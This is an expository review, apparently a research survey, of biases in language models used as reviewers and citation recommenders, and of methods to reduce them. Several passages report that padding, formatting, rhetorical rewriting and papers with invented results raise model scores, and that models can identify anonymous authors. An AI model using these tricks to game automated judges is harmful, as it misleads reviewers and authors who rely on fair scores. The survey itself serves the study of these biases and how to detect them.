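Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *WarrantScore*, ran a test closer to the NeurIPS trial, padding 1,000 reviews of submissions to a machine-learning conference. They had a model summarise each review and added the summary to the end, which raised the average length from 337 to 572 words.

In one of their measures, GPT-5 rated how well the evidence for each claim in a review supported it. The average barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test GPT-5 as an overall judge, because repeating some claims shouldn't change an average over claims much. The full WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175, but its formula has a built-in length bias because it multiplies that average by the number of words.

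They also tested a Llama model trained on people's ratings of how objective and evidence-based reviews were. It gave the padded reviews an average score of 1.05, compared with 1.68 for the originals. If people tend to reward padding, we might expect the opposite from a model that imitates their ratings. However, the model may just be a poor judge of reviews, because it also gave higher scores to reviews that another language model had classed as deficient than to those classed as sufficient.

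For whole papers, there is better evidence about rewriting than about padding. In an experiment described in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, and three AI reviewers generally gave the rewritten versions higher scores. This shows sensitivity to presentation, which is different from length bias. It may not be a bias if the rewriting made the papers clearer, since clarity is a legitimate reviewing criterion, as *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out.

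### Formatting and references, judged by people and models

The most direct way to test whether models share a human bias is to show people and models the same texts, as Soumik did on a small scale with formatting. The judges compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53%.

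With only two annotators, the human figure is uncertain, and the gap between 57% and 73% could be chance. The gap between 57% and 97% is much less likely to be. At least some models seem to favor formatting far more than these two people did. Across all of Soumik's formatting pairs, four of the five judges favored markdown more strongly than padding. Llama was the exception, at 0.40 for markdown and 0.44 for padding. GPT-4o again had the weakest preference for markdown, at 0.10.

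Hou and colleagues compared how researchers and models responded to references. They adjusted statistically for factors such as the length of each answer and how much of its content was unique, rather than adding references to an answer. For each measure, the table shows how much more or less likely a judge was to choose an answer when its lead over the other answer rose by one standard deviation.

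| Judge | More varied sources | More citations in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 points | No significant effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 points | No significant effect |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 points | −12.8 points |

The models favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, although only the researchers could open the sources and check them. A model that can't check references can treat a wide range of source names as a sign of thorough work. But answers with more varied sources may also be better in ways that the adjustment missed. Adding references to an answer while keeping its claims the same would help separate these explanations, though references aren't pure padding, because readers learn from them that evidence exists.

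The researchers also showed no significant preference for longer answers, while Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred them. At NeurIPS, by contrast, people clearly rewarded padding in reviews. People may respond differently to a long answer they have to read for information than to a long review that looks like a sign of effort. The researchers judging answers may also have given some credit for length, but the correlation would hide this if the longer answers were slightly worse.

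## Patterns in large sets of model scores and citations

Researchers can also have models score or cite thousands of unaltered papers and look for patterns. This covers far more papers and fields than a name swap or a padding test. A pattern in the scores shows who would gain or lose if someone used those scores. It usually doesn't show whether the model is biased, because the papers differ in more than age or length.

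### Higher scores for newer articles

In the largest early study of this kind, Thelwall and Kurt had GPT-4o-mini score 117,650 journal articles from 26 fields, published in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. They gave the model each article's title and abstract, along with the official guidelines for Britain's REF assessments, and it graded the article from one to four stars.

Average quality might differ between years because a database had added weaker or stronger journals. To limit this, Thelwall and Kurt used only journals that had published in all five years, and took the same number of articles from any given journal each year. They also left out the quarter of articles with the shortest abstracts or none, since some of these were letters or corrections.

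The average score was higher for 2023 than for 2003 in all 26 fields, and it rose in 101 of the 104 steps between consecutive sampled years. Scores still increased significantly with year in every field after adjustment for the length of the title and abstract and the first author's country.

Publication year explained 3.6% of the variation in scores on average, ranging from 0.6% in mathematics to 9.4% in business. Thelwall and Kurt call this a relatively small influence, which is fair if the aim is to predict one article's score. It looks larger as a gap between old and new articles:

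gap between 2003 and 2023 = correlation × 20 years / standard deviation of the sampled years

The average correlation between publication year and score was 0.18, and the standard deviation of the five publication years is 7.1 years. If scores rise steadily, the newest articles score about half a standard deviation higher than the oldest, similar to the effect of padding on the reviews at NeurIPS 2022. This gap is about 0.9 standard deviations in business and 0.2 in mathematics. For articles five years apart, the average gap is about 0.13. Each article was scored only once, and the noise in single scores makes the gap look smaller than it would with averaged scores.

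The human panels in the 2014 REF did not generally score older submissions lower, but the model's scores would also rise very little over the six years those submissions covered.

### Why the date may not be the cause

The model's instructions didn't include the publication date. Thelwall and Kurt followed earlier studies, which supplied only a title and abstract because that input had produced the best scores. Unlike in the tests with date labels, the article's text was GPT-4o-mini's only evidence of its age.

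Hindsight is probably part of the explanation. Originality is one of the criteria in the REF guidelines, and a model trained on twenty more years of research may rate a technique that was new in 2003 as routine. A human assessor who knows the date can allow for this. The differences between fields fit this explanation, since a 2003 article on online shopping has become more dated than a theorem from the same year.

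Changes in writing could also raise scores. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two newer models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. With one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, "we" appeared in 56% of the higher-scoring half of abstracts and 39% of the lower-scoring half, and "novel" appeared in 12% and 6%. An earlier analysis of 122,331 REF articles, which Thelwall cites, found that human assessors also gave higher scores to articles written in the first person. If authors wrote this way more often in 2023 than in 2003, scores would rise even if the model had no preference for new work.

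Scores were already rising between 2003 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so abstracts polished with ChatGPT can't explain the whole rise. Some authors may have used it this way in 2023, which might have raised their scores.

The articles may have improved. Thelwall and Kurt acknowledge that a journal's quality may have changed over twenty years, because a new editor or a change of scope can affect it.

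The model may also have guessed the dates and preferred newer work, which would be recency bias. These scores can't distinguish recency bias from the other explanations. A better test would be to show the model the same 2003 abstract with its true date, a later date and no date.

The model seems to have scored older articles lower as a group, but it showed little sign of being worse at telling good ones from bad. Its scores correlated with citation counts at 0.23 to 0.25 in each of the four years studied, from 2003 to 2018. Whatever the reason for the lower scores, a university that compared researchers on raw scores would put those with older work at a disadvantage.

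### Longer abstracts and fuller texts

Articles with longer abstracts also got higher scores. After adjustment for year and country, the relationship was positive in all 26 fields and significant in 23. Before adjustment, abstract length explained 3.3% of the variation on average, about as much as year did.

Thelwall and Kurt think most of this may not be bias. They expect case reports and other short contributions, which have short abstracts, to be weaker on average. Some low-scoring veterinary journals published summaries for local practitioners, such as one on dental disease in pet rabbits. These summaries had short abstracts because they had no methods to describe.

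But longer abstracts also tended to score higher within a single journal. Thelwall and Kurt found average correlations of 0.11 to 0.25 in five fields, which they chose because the overall relationship was strongest there. Case reports could explain some of this too. The model saw only the title and abstract, so a longer abstract also gave it more facts about the study.

Thelwall's 2026 study compared language models' scores for the same articles with and without the full text. Adding the full text raised the average from 2.46 to 2.61 stars with GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 with Gemma 3 27B. The average rose in all 15 journals with both models. A well-calibrated judge's average would stay about the same, because reading more would raise some scores and lower others, so at least one set of scores must be biased. The models may reward length, or they may score articles too low when the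 evidence isn't in the text provided.

### Longer papers

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, looked for a length bias in reviews of full papers. They gave 1,000 papers to each of three automatic reviewing systems running on GPT-4o. A separate model, trained on human reviews and their ratings, then turned the automatic reviews into ratings. When Ye and colleagues sorted the papers into six groups by length, the share with positive ratings generally rose with length.

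They interpret this as a potential bias but note that longer papers may contain more detail. The comparison doesn't show how human reviewers rated the same six groups, so people may follow the same pattern.

Another of their experiments suggests that length itself had a modest effect. When the systems received only the title, abstract and introduction, the average rating fell from 5.34 to 5.11 out of 10 in one system, and by about 0.05 in the other two. If the systems strongly rewarded length, removing most of a paper should have lowered the ratings more. However, shortening a paper also hides its flaws, which could have offset a penalty for being short.

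*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores with those from the original human reviews of 240 papers in 17 research areas. Models gave longer papers higher average scores, whether they received the text or images of the pages. Human scores didn't follow this trend, and Gao and colleagues conclude that models overvalue length regardless of quality.

This is better evidence than a rise in model scores alone, because if the longer papers were simply better, the human reviewers should have noticed too. But Gao and colleagues report the direction of the trend, not its size. The models also matched human scores poorly overall, and even the largest was off by an average of about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The model and human scores could have diverged because the models respond to something else that longer papers tend to have, such as more experiments.

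### When the shorter papers win

In a third study, models preferred shorter papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had an automatic research system write another 100 from the same keywords. The system used two DeepSeek models and made up plausible experimental results instead of running experiments. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers.

| Papers | Average length | Average score | Reached the acceptance threshold |
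| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | 5,548 words | 5.94 | 49% |
| Written by models | 4,615 words | 6.21 | 78% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also gave the machine-written papers higher average scores, in a smaller test on three topics.

Across all 200 papers, the correlation between length and score was −0.19, but DeepSeek-R1 could still be biased towards longer papers. The machine-written papers were both shorter and higher-scoring, so anything else about them that raised their scores would produce a negative correlation. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 added 0.1 points for every extra 1,000 words and 0.37 points for a machine-like style. The machine-written papers would lose about 0.09 points for being shorter and still score 0.28 points higher, almost exactly the gap that Li and colleagues found.

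Li and colleagues found more direct evidence that style mattered. They had a model rephrase parts of human-written papers while preserving their content. After it rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The model's own phrasing seems to have caused the increase, unless the rewriting also made the papers clearer.

People didn't share the preference for machine-written papers. Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead, and two people judged each pair without knowing which paper was machine-written. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the machine-written one in 10, with three ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that people prefer human-written papers. It is stronger evidence that they disagreed with the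 model, which had favoured the machine-written paper in all 15 pairs.

But the choice of pairs exaggerates the disagreement. The largest leads tend to occur where the model's errors happen to favour the machine-written paper, so people would probably agree with the model more often on an ordinary pair.

### Which papers models cite

Models that draft literature reviews or suggest references also affect which papers get attention, and they tend to choose papers that already have many citations. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 filled in references for existing papers. The papers they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those people had chosen for the same type of citation.

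In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references from memory and checked 69,557 of them in scholarly databases. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% had no confirmed match. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. This contrast overstates any bias, because the instructions asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and anyone following them would choose highly cited papers.

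Some of the skew may come from the training data. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of published research. Papers that are free to read or often mentioned by other authors probably appear more often in training text, so a model can reproduce their titles more reliably. That would favour famous papers even if the model made no judgement about their quality.

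There is less evidence on prestigious journals. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025) in which models that generated reference lists favoured prestigious venues and highly cited work. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Petiska in which ChatGPT wrote literature reviews in environmental science and favoured highly cited papers from well-known journals. Neither result shows that a model responded to a journal's name, because papers in those journals also tend to be cited more and may be better.

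### Newer or older papers

Researchers disagree about whether models cite newer or older work than people do, and they set the models different tasks.

| Study | Models' task | Age of the papers chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues | List 50 papers in a branch of AI | Newer than an expert list of important papers |
| Algaba and colleagues, summarised by He | Generate a reference list | Newer |
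| Petiska, summarised by Tian and colleagues | Write a literature review in environmental science | Older |
| *Citing Less Critically* | Fill in references for existing papers | Older where people cite their newest work |

The benchmark explains at least some of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues built their list of important papers by ranking papers by citations and then screening them by hand. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the list favours older ones. A model that named a typical range of well-known papers would look biased towards new ones by comparison.

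The same benchmark makes their citation result harder to interpret. Their abstract says that models tend to recommend papers with more citations, but their results section says that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the expert list. The lower average is unsurprising given how they made the list, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that models choose more highly cited papers than authors do.

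The purpose of a citation matters too. In *Citing Less Critically*, people cited their newest references when contrasting a paper with other work, presumably because authors need to address the latest competing results. The models leaned towards older papers in these citations. They may not have known the latest work, or they may have chosen famous papers, which tend to be older because papers take years to become famous.

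Naser's results show how imperfect memory can make a model's references older. When the instructions asked for recent work, 74% of references had no confirmed match, compared with 55% when they asked for seminal work. If a model gives the same number of references for each instruction, about 63% of the confirmed ones will come from the request for seminal work, so discarding the rest makes the list older.

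A search tool that supplies real papers to choose from would remove much of this effect. Results from models citing from memory may therefore not apply well to research assistants that search first.

### Choosing with names and citation counts hidden

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 real candidate papers with most signs of status removed. The papers were about knowledge distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a larger one. The researchers kept each paper's title and abstract, gave it an invented author and a random year, and hid its journal or conference and its citation count.

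Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote short reviews and position papers. For each piece, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers, so every paper had the same chance of being seen. The model could cite at most ten, so it had to choose among them.

If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. Each model's top 12 received between 23% and 30%. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although it was given each paper about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. Models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company.

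To find out what drove these choices, Alemohammad and colleagues paired the titles and abstracts with different authors, years and positions in the list. GPT-5 mini still tended to prefer the same titles and abstracts. In the main design, they accounted for about 89% of the variation in how often it cited each paper. Rewording them without changing their meaning made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just recognising familiar sentences.

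The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. Thelwall found a similar pattern in the life sciences, where GPT-OSS-120B scored articles about genes and cells higher than those about patients and questionnaires. A reference list skewed towards highly cited papers is weak evidence of prestige bias. If people also cite papers on core methods more often, a model with this preference will favour highly cited work even without information about its authors or citation counts.

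Fame might still have shaped these preferences indirectly. A model may have learned from past citations what important papers tend to be about, and it might recognise a paper from its ideas even after rewording. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned earlier citation habits or reached a similar judgement of what makes a paper worth citing.

Eight human experts chose papers from the same lists for 53 of the 120 tasks. The 12 papers they chose most often made up 18.9% of their selections, compared with 18.7% for random choices on those tasks and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models. Unlike the experts, the models also had to write, but their choices stayed concentrated when they only had to select papers, so the writing doesn't explain the difference.

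The experts' results don't prove that the models were wrong. One expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, although leaving that person out didn't change the conclusion. An expert who paid little attention to the abstracts would also make choices that look random. The models may have been applying a consistent standard that the experts didn't. Nobody measured which selections made the better literature review.

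The invented surname and year had a small effect, together accounting for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. The year, which ranged from 2017 to 2022, explained less than 2% on its own. Most of the rest came from the surnames, even though they were random and unrelated to the papers. The surnames' length and first letter didn't explain their effect.

Names can also affect citations by suggesting an author's gender. In a study by He, four models chose from lists of real references with invented male or female authors. GPT-4o selected papers with male authors more often when one gender outnumbered the other, but showed no significant preference when the numbers were equal.

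In name swaps such as Macharla Vasu's, where each university had only one or two invented authors, the effect of a random surname on a model can also be mistaken for an effect of the university.

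## Attempts to remove the influence of names, dates and length

The simplest remedy for prestige bias is to hide the authors' names. The blinding trials suggest this helps, but it can only work if reviewers can't tell who wrote the paper anyway.

### How often people recognise anonymous authors

In 2016, three conferences on software engineering and programming languages asked reviewers to name an author of each anonymous paper if they thought they knew one. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues analysed the answers in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017).

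| Conference | Reviews | Reviews with a guess | Share of those guesses that were right | Papers with at least one right guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASE | 1,029 | 14% | 72% | 25% |
| OOPSLA | 636 | 30% | 85% | 50% |
| PLDI | 1,154 | 26% | 74% | 44% |

Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess of an author's identity. But reviewers who guessed were usually right, and each paper had at least three reviewers, so for half of the OOPSLA papers, at least one reviewer correctly identified an author. Experts on a topic guessed more often than other reviewers but were not significantly more accurate. ASE reviewers most often said they had guessed from the paper's topic. Others had noticed references to the authors' earlier work, data or code, or had already read a draft.

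PLDI accepted 22% of papers whose authorship a reviewer guessed correctly, 25% of those with only wrong guesses, and 7% of those with no guesses. The similar rates for correct and wrong guesses suggest that recognising the real authors does not explain the higher acceptance. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to attach a known name to work they already liked. Reviewers may also have given higher scores because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the author was well known. At ASE, acceptance rates barely differed between the three groups.

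Reviewers can find out who wrote a paper without guessing if it has been posted as a preprint. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) studied 5,050 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020 and found that, among papers posted online before review, those by better-known authors were more likely to be accepted. Reviewers with low confidence in their own reviews were more likely to give high scores to papers by well-known authors and low scores to the rest. These are correlations, and the well-known authors may have written better papers.

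*Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a critic who calls hiding names "review theater", a substitute for harder reforms such as choosing committees that resemble the people who submit. The data on reviewers' guesses about authorship don't support the strongest form of this complaint, because most reviewers apparently didn't know whose paper they were reading. But the data do suggest that blinding protects some papers much better than others, since 40% of the guesses at PLDI were about 13% of the papers.

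### How often models recognise them

Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from ten published articles, but GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them. The model had no internet access and the articles were published after its training data ended, but that data already contained the titles and names from earlier versions and press coverage. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any of the authors.

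Newer tests use papers that a model can't have seen. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5 72B a title, an abstract and five possible authors who worked on similar topics. The model picked the true author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers.

Random guessing would score 20%. The researchers ranked the true author last 39% of the time, about twice the chance rate, which suggests a problem with the task or the scoring. It is therefore safer to compare the model with chance than with the researchers, and the model did about twice as well as chance.

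Having only five candidates made the task easier than it would be in practice. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models no list of candidates and no web access. They used 120 papers on language processing posted in October 2026, after the models' training data ended. Of the 90 papers left after excluding those that a detector classed as AI-written, Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46% (95% interval about 36% to 57%).

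Much of the information that identifies a paper's author is in its subject matter. For 34 papers that the detector classed as human-written, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked who wrote it, it answered correctly for 76%.

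This makes the usual precautions less effective. Opus 5.5 identified an author of 61% of papers that cited the authors' own work, but also 30% of those that didn't. When another model rewrote all 120 papers to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewriting protected peer reviewers better, cutting the share that Opus 5.5 and another model could name from about 41% to about 15% on a set of private reviews.

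Models mostly recognise people they know a lot about. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,136 unpublished reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The share was 76% for reviewers whose names it rated as very familiar and zero for those whose names it rated as unknown. If the same is true of papers, hiding names from a model will fail most often for famous authors, who have the most to gain from being recognised.

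None of these experiments measured whether recognition changes a score. A model that can name an author when asked may still not use that information when reviewing. Researchers could test this by comparing scores for recognisable papers with scores for disguised versions of the same papers.

### What a program can enforce

Howell and colleagues argue that blinding a model can, in theory, be mechanical and verifiable, because conference organisers control its whole input. The organisers can delete the author line, switch off web search, start every review without memory of earlier ones, and keep a record of exactly what they sent. They can ask human reviewers not to search for a paper's title, but they can't stop them from searching or make them forget a talk they heard about the work.

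The record of what the organisers sent doesn't show what information the model already had. They could ask the model to name the author before using it to judge a paper, as Howell and colleagues did. But whether it names anyone may depend on how much reasoning it does. When Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on Reddit comments by writers it was slightly familiar with, it identified the writer of 8% of the comments at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest.

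Organisers can also overlook identifying details in file names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that labels in the file names of 90 texts shifted models' scores. On average, the judges scored texts slightly higher when the file name indicated a human author rather than a language model, and often scored them lower still when it gave no information about the author. The effect varied between texts, often by more than its average size. The study recommends scrambling such details before the model reads anything.

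### Telling a judge to ignore a cue

Giving a judge an instruction takes less work than editing its input. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning a judge about a particular bias helps it choose a correct answer over a wrong one. In the authority test, the wrong answers carried invented citations and references to institutions such as MIT, while the correct answers were plain. They also tried self-critique, in which the judge checks its first verdict for the bias and then decides again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

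| Judge and test | No warning | Warning | Self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority | 79 | 91 | 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b, authority | 71 | 83 | 82 |
| Gemma 4 26B, authority | 51 | 75 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94 | 95 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76 | 75 | 92 |

Warnings reduced authority bias considerably but barely reduced length bias, while self-critique reduced both. Of Claude's 106 mistakes on authority, self-critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In its self-critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as invented but still described its verdict as unbiased.

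Yin and colleagues' authority result does not show that the warning made judges fairer, because the answer with the impressive citations was always wrong. A judge that reacted to the warning by marking down every citation would also have improved. Ruling this out would require pairs in which the correct answer had the citations.

Strong instructions can also make a judge less useful. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash increasingly strict instructions to ignore source labels and citation formatting. On one set of pairs with identical content, GPT-5.5 had chosen the answer with citations 86% of the time. The strictest instructions removed this kind of preference.

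The instructions also made the judges miss real differences. In each of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the plain one gave its full reasoning and the one with citations left out or weakened a step. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the better answer essentially every time. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instructions, which the researchers meant as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time.

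Zhao and colleagues got much better results by removing the cues before judging. A model first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion and supporting steps, and then a judge compared the records. Each of the three judges tested chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. The method costs five to six times as much as a single judgement. Some of the judging also happens during the rewriting, because the model notes which support is missing.

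These tests concern citations and length in short answers. No one seems to have published a test of telling a model to ignore the author's name on a manuscript. Howell and colleagues cite research on other high-stakes decisions in which instructions to be fair had only superficial or unstable effects. The nearest evidence on dates comes from Marioriyad and colleagues, who found that judges can mention a date label and still favour the newer text.

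### Length-controlled scoring

A researcher can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its verdicts afterwards. The best-known method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a standard chatbot. The chatbot's score is its win rate, which was easy to inflate. One version of GPT-4 won 23% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to give as much detail as possible.

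Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's verdicts with an equation:

log odds of winning = quality term + b × tanh(length difference / typical length difference) + request term

The quality term is specific to the chatbot, and the request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 then levels off at 1, so each additional word counts for less. After the terms are estimated, the length difference is set to zero to calculate how often the chatbot would have won if the answers had been equally long.

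Suppose b is 1, and a chatbot has a quality term of −0.4 and writes answers that are longer than the standard ones by one typical difference. Without the request term, its log odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a win rate of 59%. With the length difference set to zero, the log odds are −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40%, so the chatbot had been winning because its answers were longer.

After the correction, the scores of that version of GPT-4 ranged only from 42% to 52%. The benchmark's ranking of chatbots also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the improvement is 0.07.

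The main objection is that the length term can also absorb the value of useful detail. If a chatbot's longer answers are better because they explain more, the equation has no way to tell that from padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared win rates from people and from a GPT-4 judge for three sets of GPT-4 answers:

| Type of answer | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
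| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 11% | 16% | 35% |
| Detailed | 62% | 66% | 54% |
| Enhanced for quality | 67% | 70% | 49% |

In all three cases, the correction moved the judge's scores further from those of the human raters. Comparing each answer with a standard answer of similar length worked better, bringing the judge's scores within about one point of the human ones. But people also reward padding, as the NeurIPS trial showed, so a judge that agrees with them may share their bias. The length-controlled figure for the best answers still looks too low, since it suggests they were no better than the standard answers.

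Dubois and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to papers. They had hundreds of answers of varying lengths from each chatbot, whereas a paper usually has one length and a handful of scores.

### Comparing papers within a field and year

Old papers can get low scores from a model for reasons unrelated to their merit, and Thelwall and Kurt recommend comparing each article only with others from its field and year. One way to do this is:

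adjusted score = (score − average for that field and year) / standard deviation for that field and year

If a 2003 article scores 2.7 stars in a group with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its adjusted score is +1. A 2023 article that scores 2.8 in a group with an average of 2.8 gets an adjusted score of 0. The newer article has the higher raw score, but the older one scores higher relative to other articles from its time.

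Scores vary by field as well as by year. In Thelwall and Kurt's data, biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had higher average scores in every year than any other field had in any year, and veterinary science was near the bottom throughout. A university that compared raw scores across fields would therefore rate its veterinary researchers below its mathematicians.

The adjustment assumes that every group is equally good on average. If research in a field improved between 2003 and 2023, the adjustment hides that improvement. The adjustment also doesn't remove biases within a group, such as a preference for longer abstracts. Thelwall and Kurt advise a separate check for sets of articles with short abstracts.

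The comparison group also has to be large. The average of a 25-article group is uncertain by about 0.2 standard deviations. The typical gap between articles five years apart was only about 0.13, so adjusting with groups that small could add more error than it removes.

### Averaging over swapped labels

If a label can't be left out, the judge can assess each text under every label and average the scores. For example, a paper's average score under the 16 institutions that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used would be fairer than its score under any one of them, because every paper would be judged under the same set of names.

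Averaging a paper's scores over different labels removes their influence completely only if the labels affect every paper equally. Suppose a famous institution adds 0.6 points to a theoretical paper's score and 0.2 to an applied paper's, compared with an obscure institution. Averaging over the two institutions leaves the theoretical paper with a bonus of 0.3 and the applied one with 0.1, an undeserved gap of 0.2. The variation between texts in the file-name experiment suggests that this problem is realistic. Averaging over several models instead would cancel only the biases on which they differ, and all nine models in Macharla Vasu's study favoured the stronger institutions.

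Deleting names is easier than swapping them and usually better. Swapping is more useful for order, since one of two texts has to come first. Soumik had judges compare each pair in both orders and counted the result as a tie if the two verdicts differed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points. The judges already had almost no preference for either position, so the gain may come from turning close calls into ties.

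The same rule would work for dates, but it would turn at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on factual answers in the date-label test into ties.

### Model reviewers at conferences

Conferences have begun to use models officially, in different roles. At ICLR 2025, a model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, so it could affect decisions on papers only through the changes reviewers made. AAAI 2026 went further and provided model-written reviews of all main-track papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues list ICML 2026 among the conferences that use models in reviewing or allow reviewers to use them. ICML probably just allows reviewers to use them, since Fichtl and colleagues found in a May 2026 survey of 63 AI conferences that only AAAI had an active system of its own.

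All three conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a model given only the submitted paper would not have seen them. But neither Howell and colleagues nor Fichtl and colleagues, who describe the ICLR and AAAI systems, specify what author information the models received or mention any check for prestige, recency or length bias. Organisers could easily run such a check by putting a sample of papers through the same system again with invented names, different dates or added filler.

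Unofficial use is harder to control. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI in peer review. Of the 63 conferences, 13 prohibited AI use, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 prohibiting it. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may leave web search on or upload a preprint that includes the names, and the organisers have no record of what the model received.
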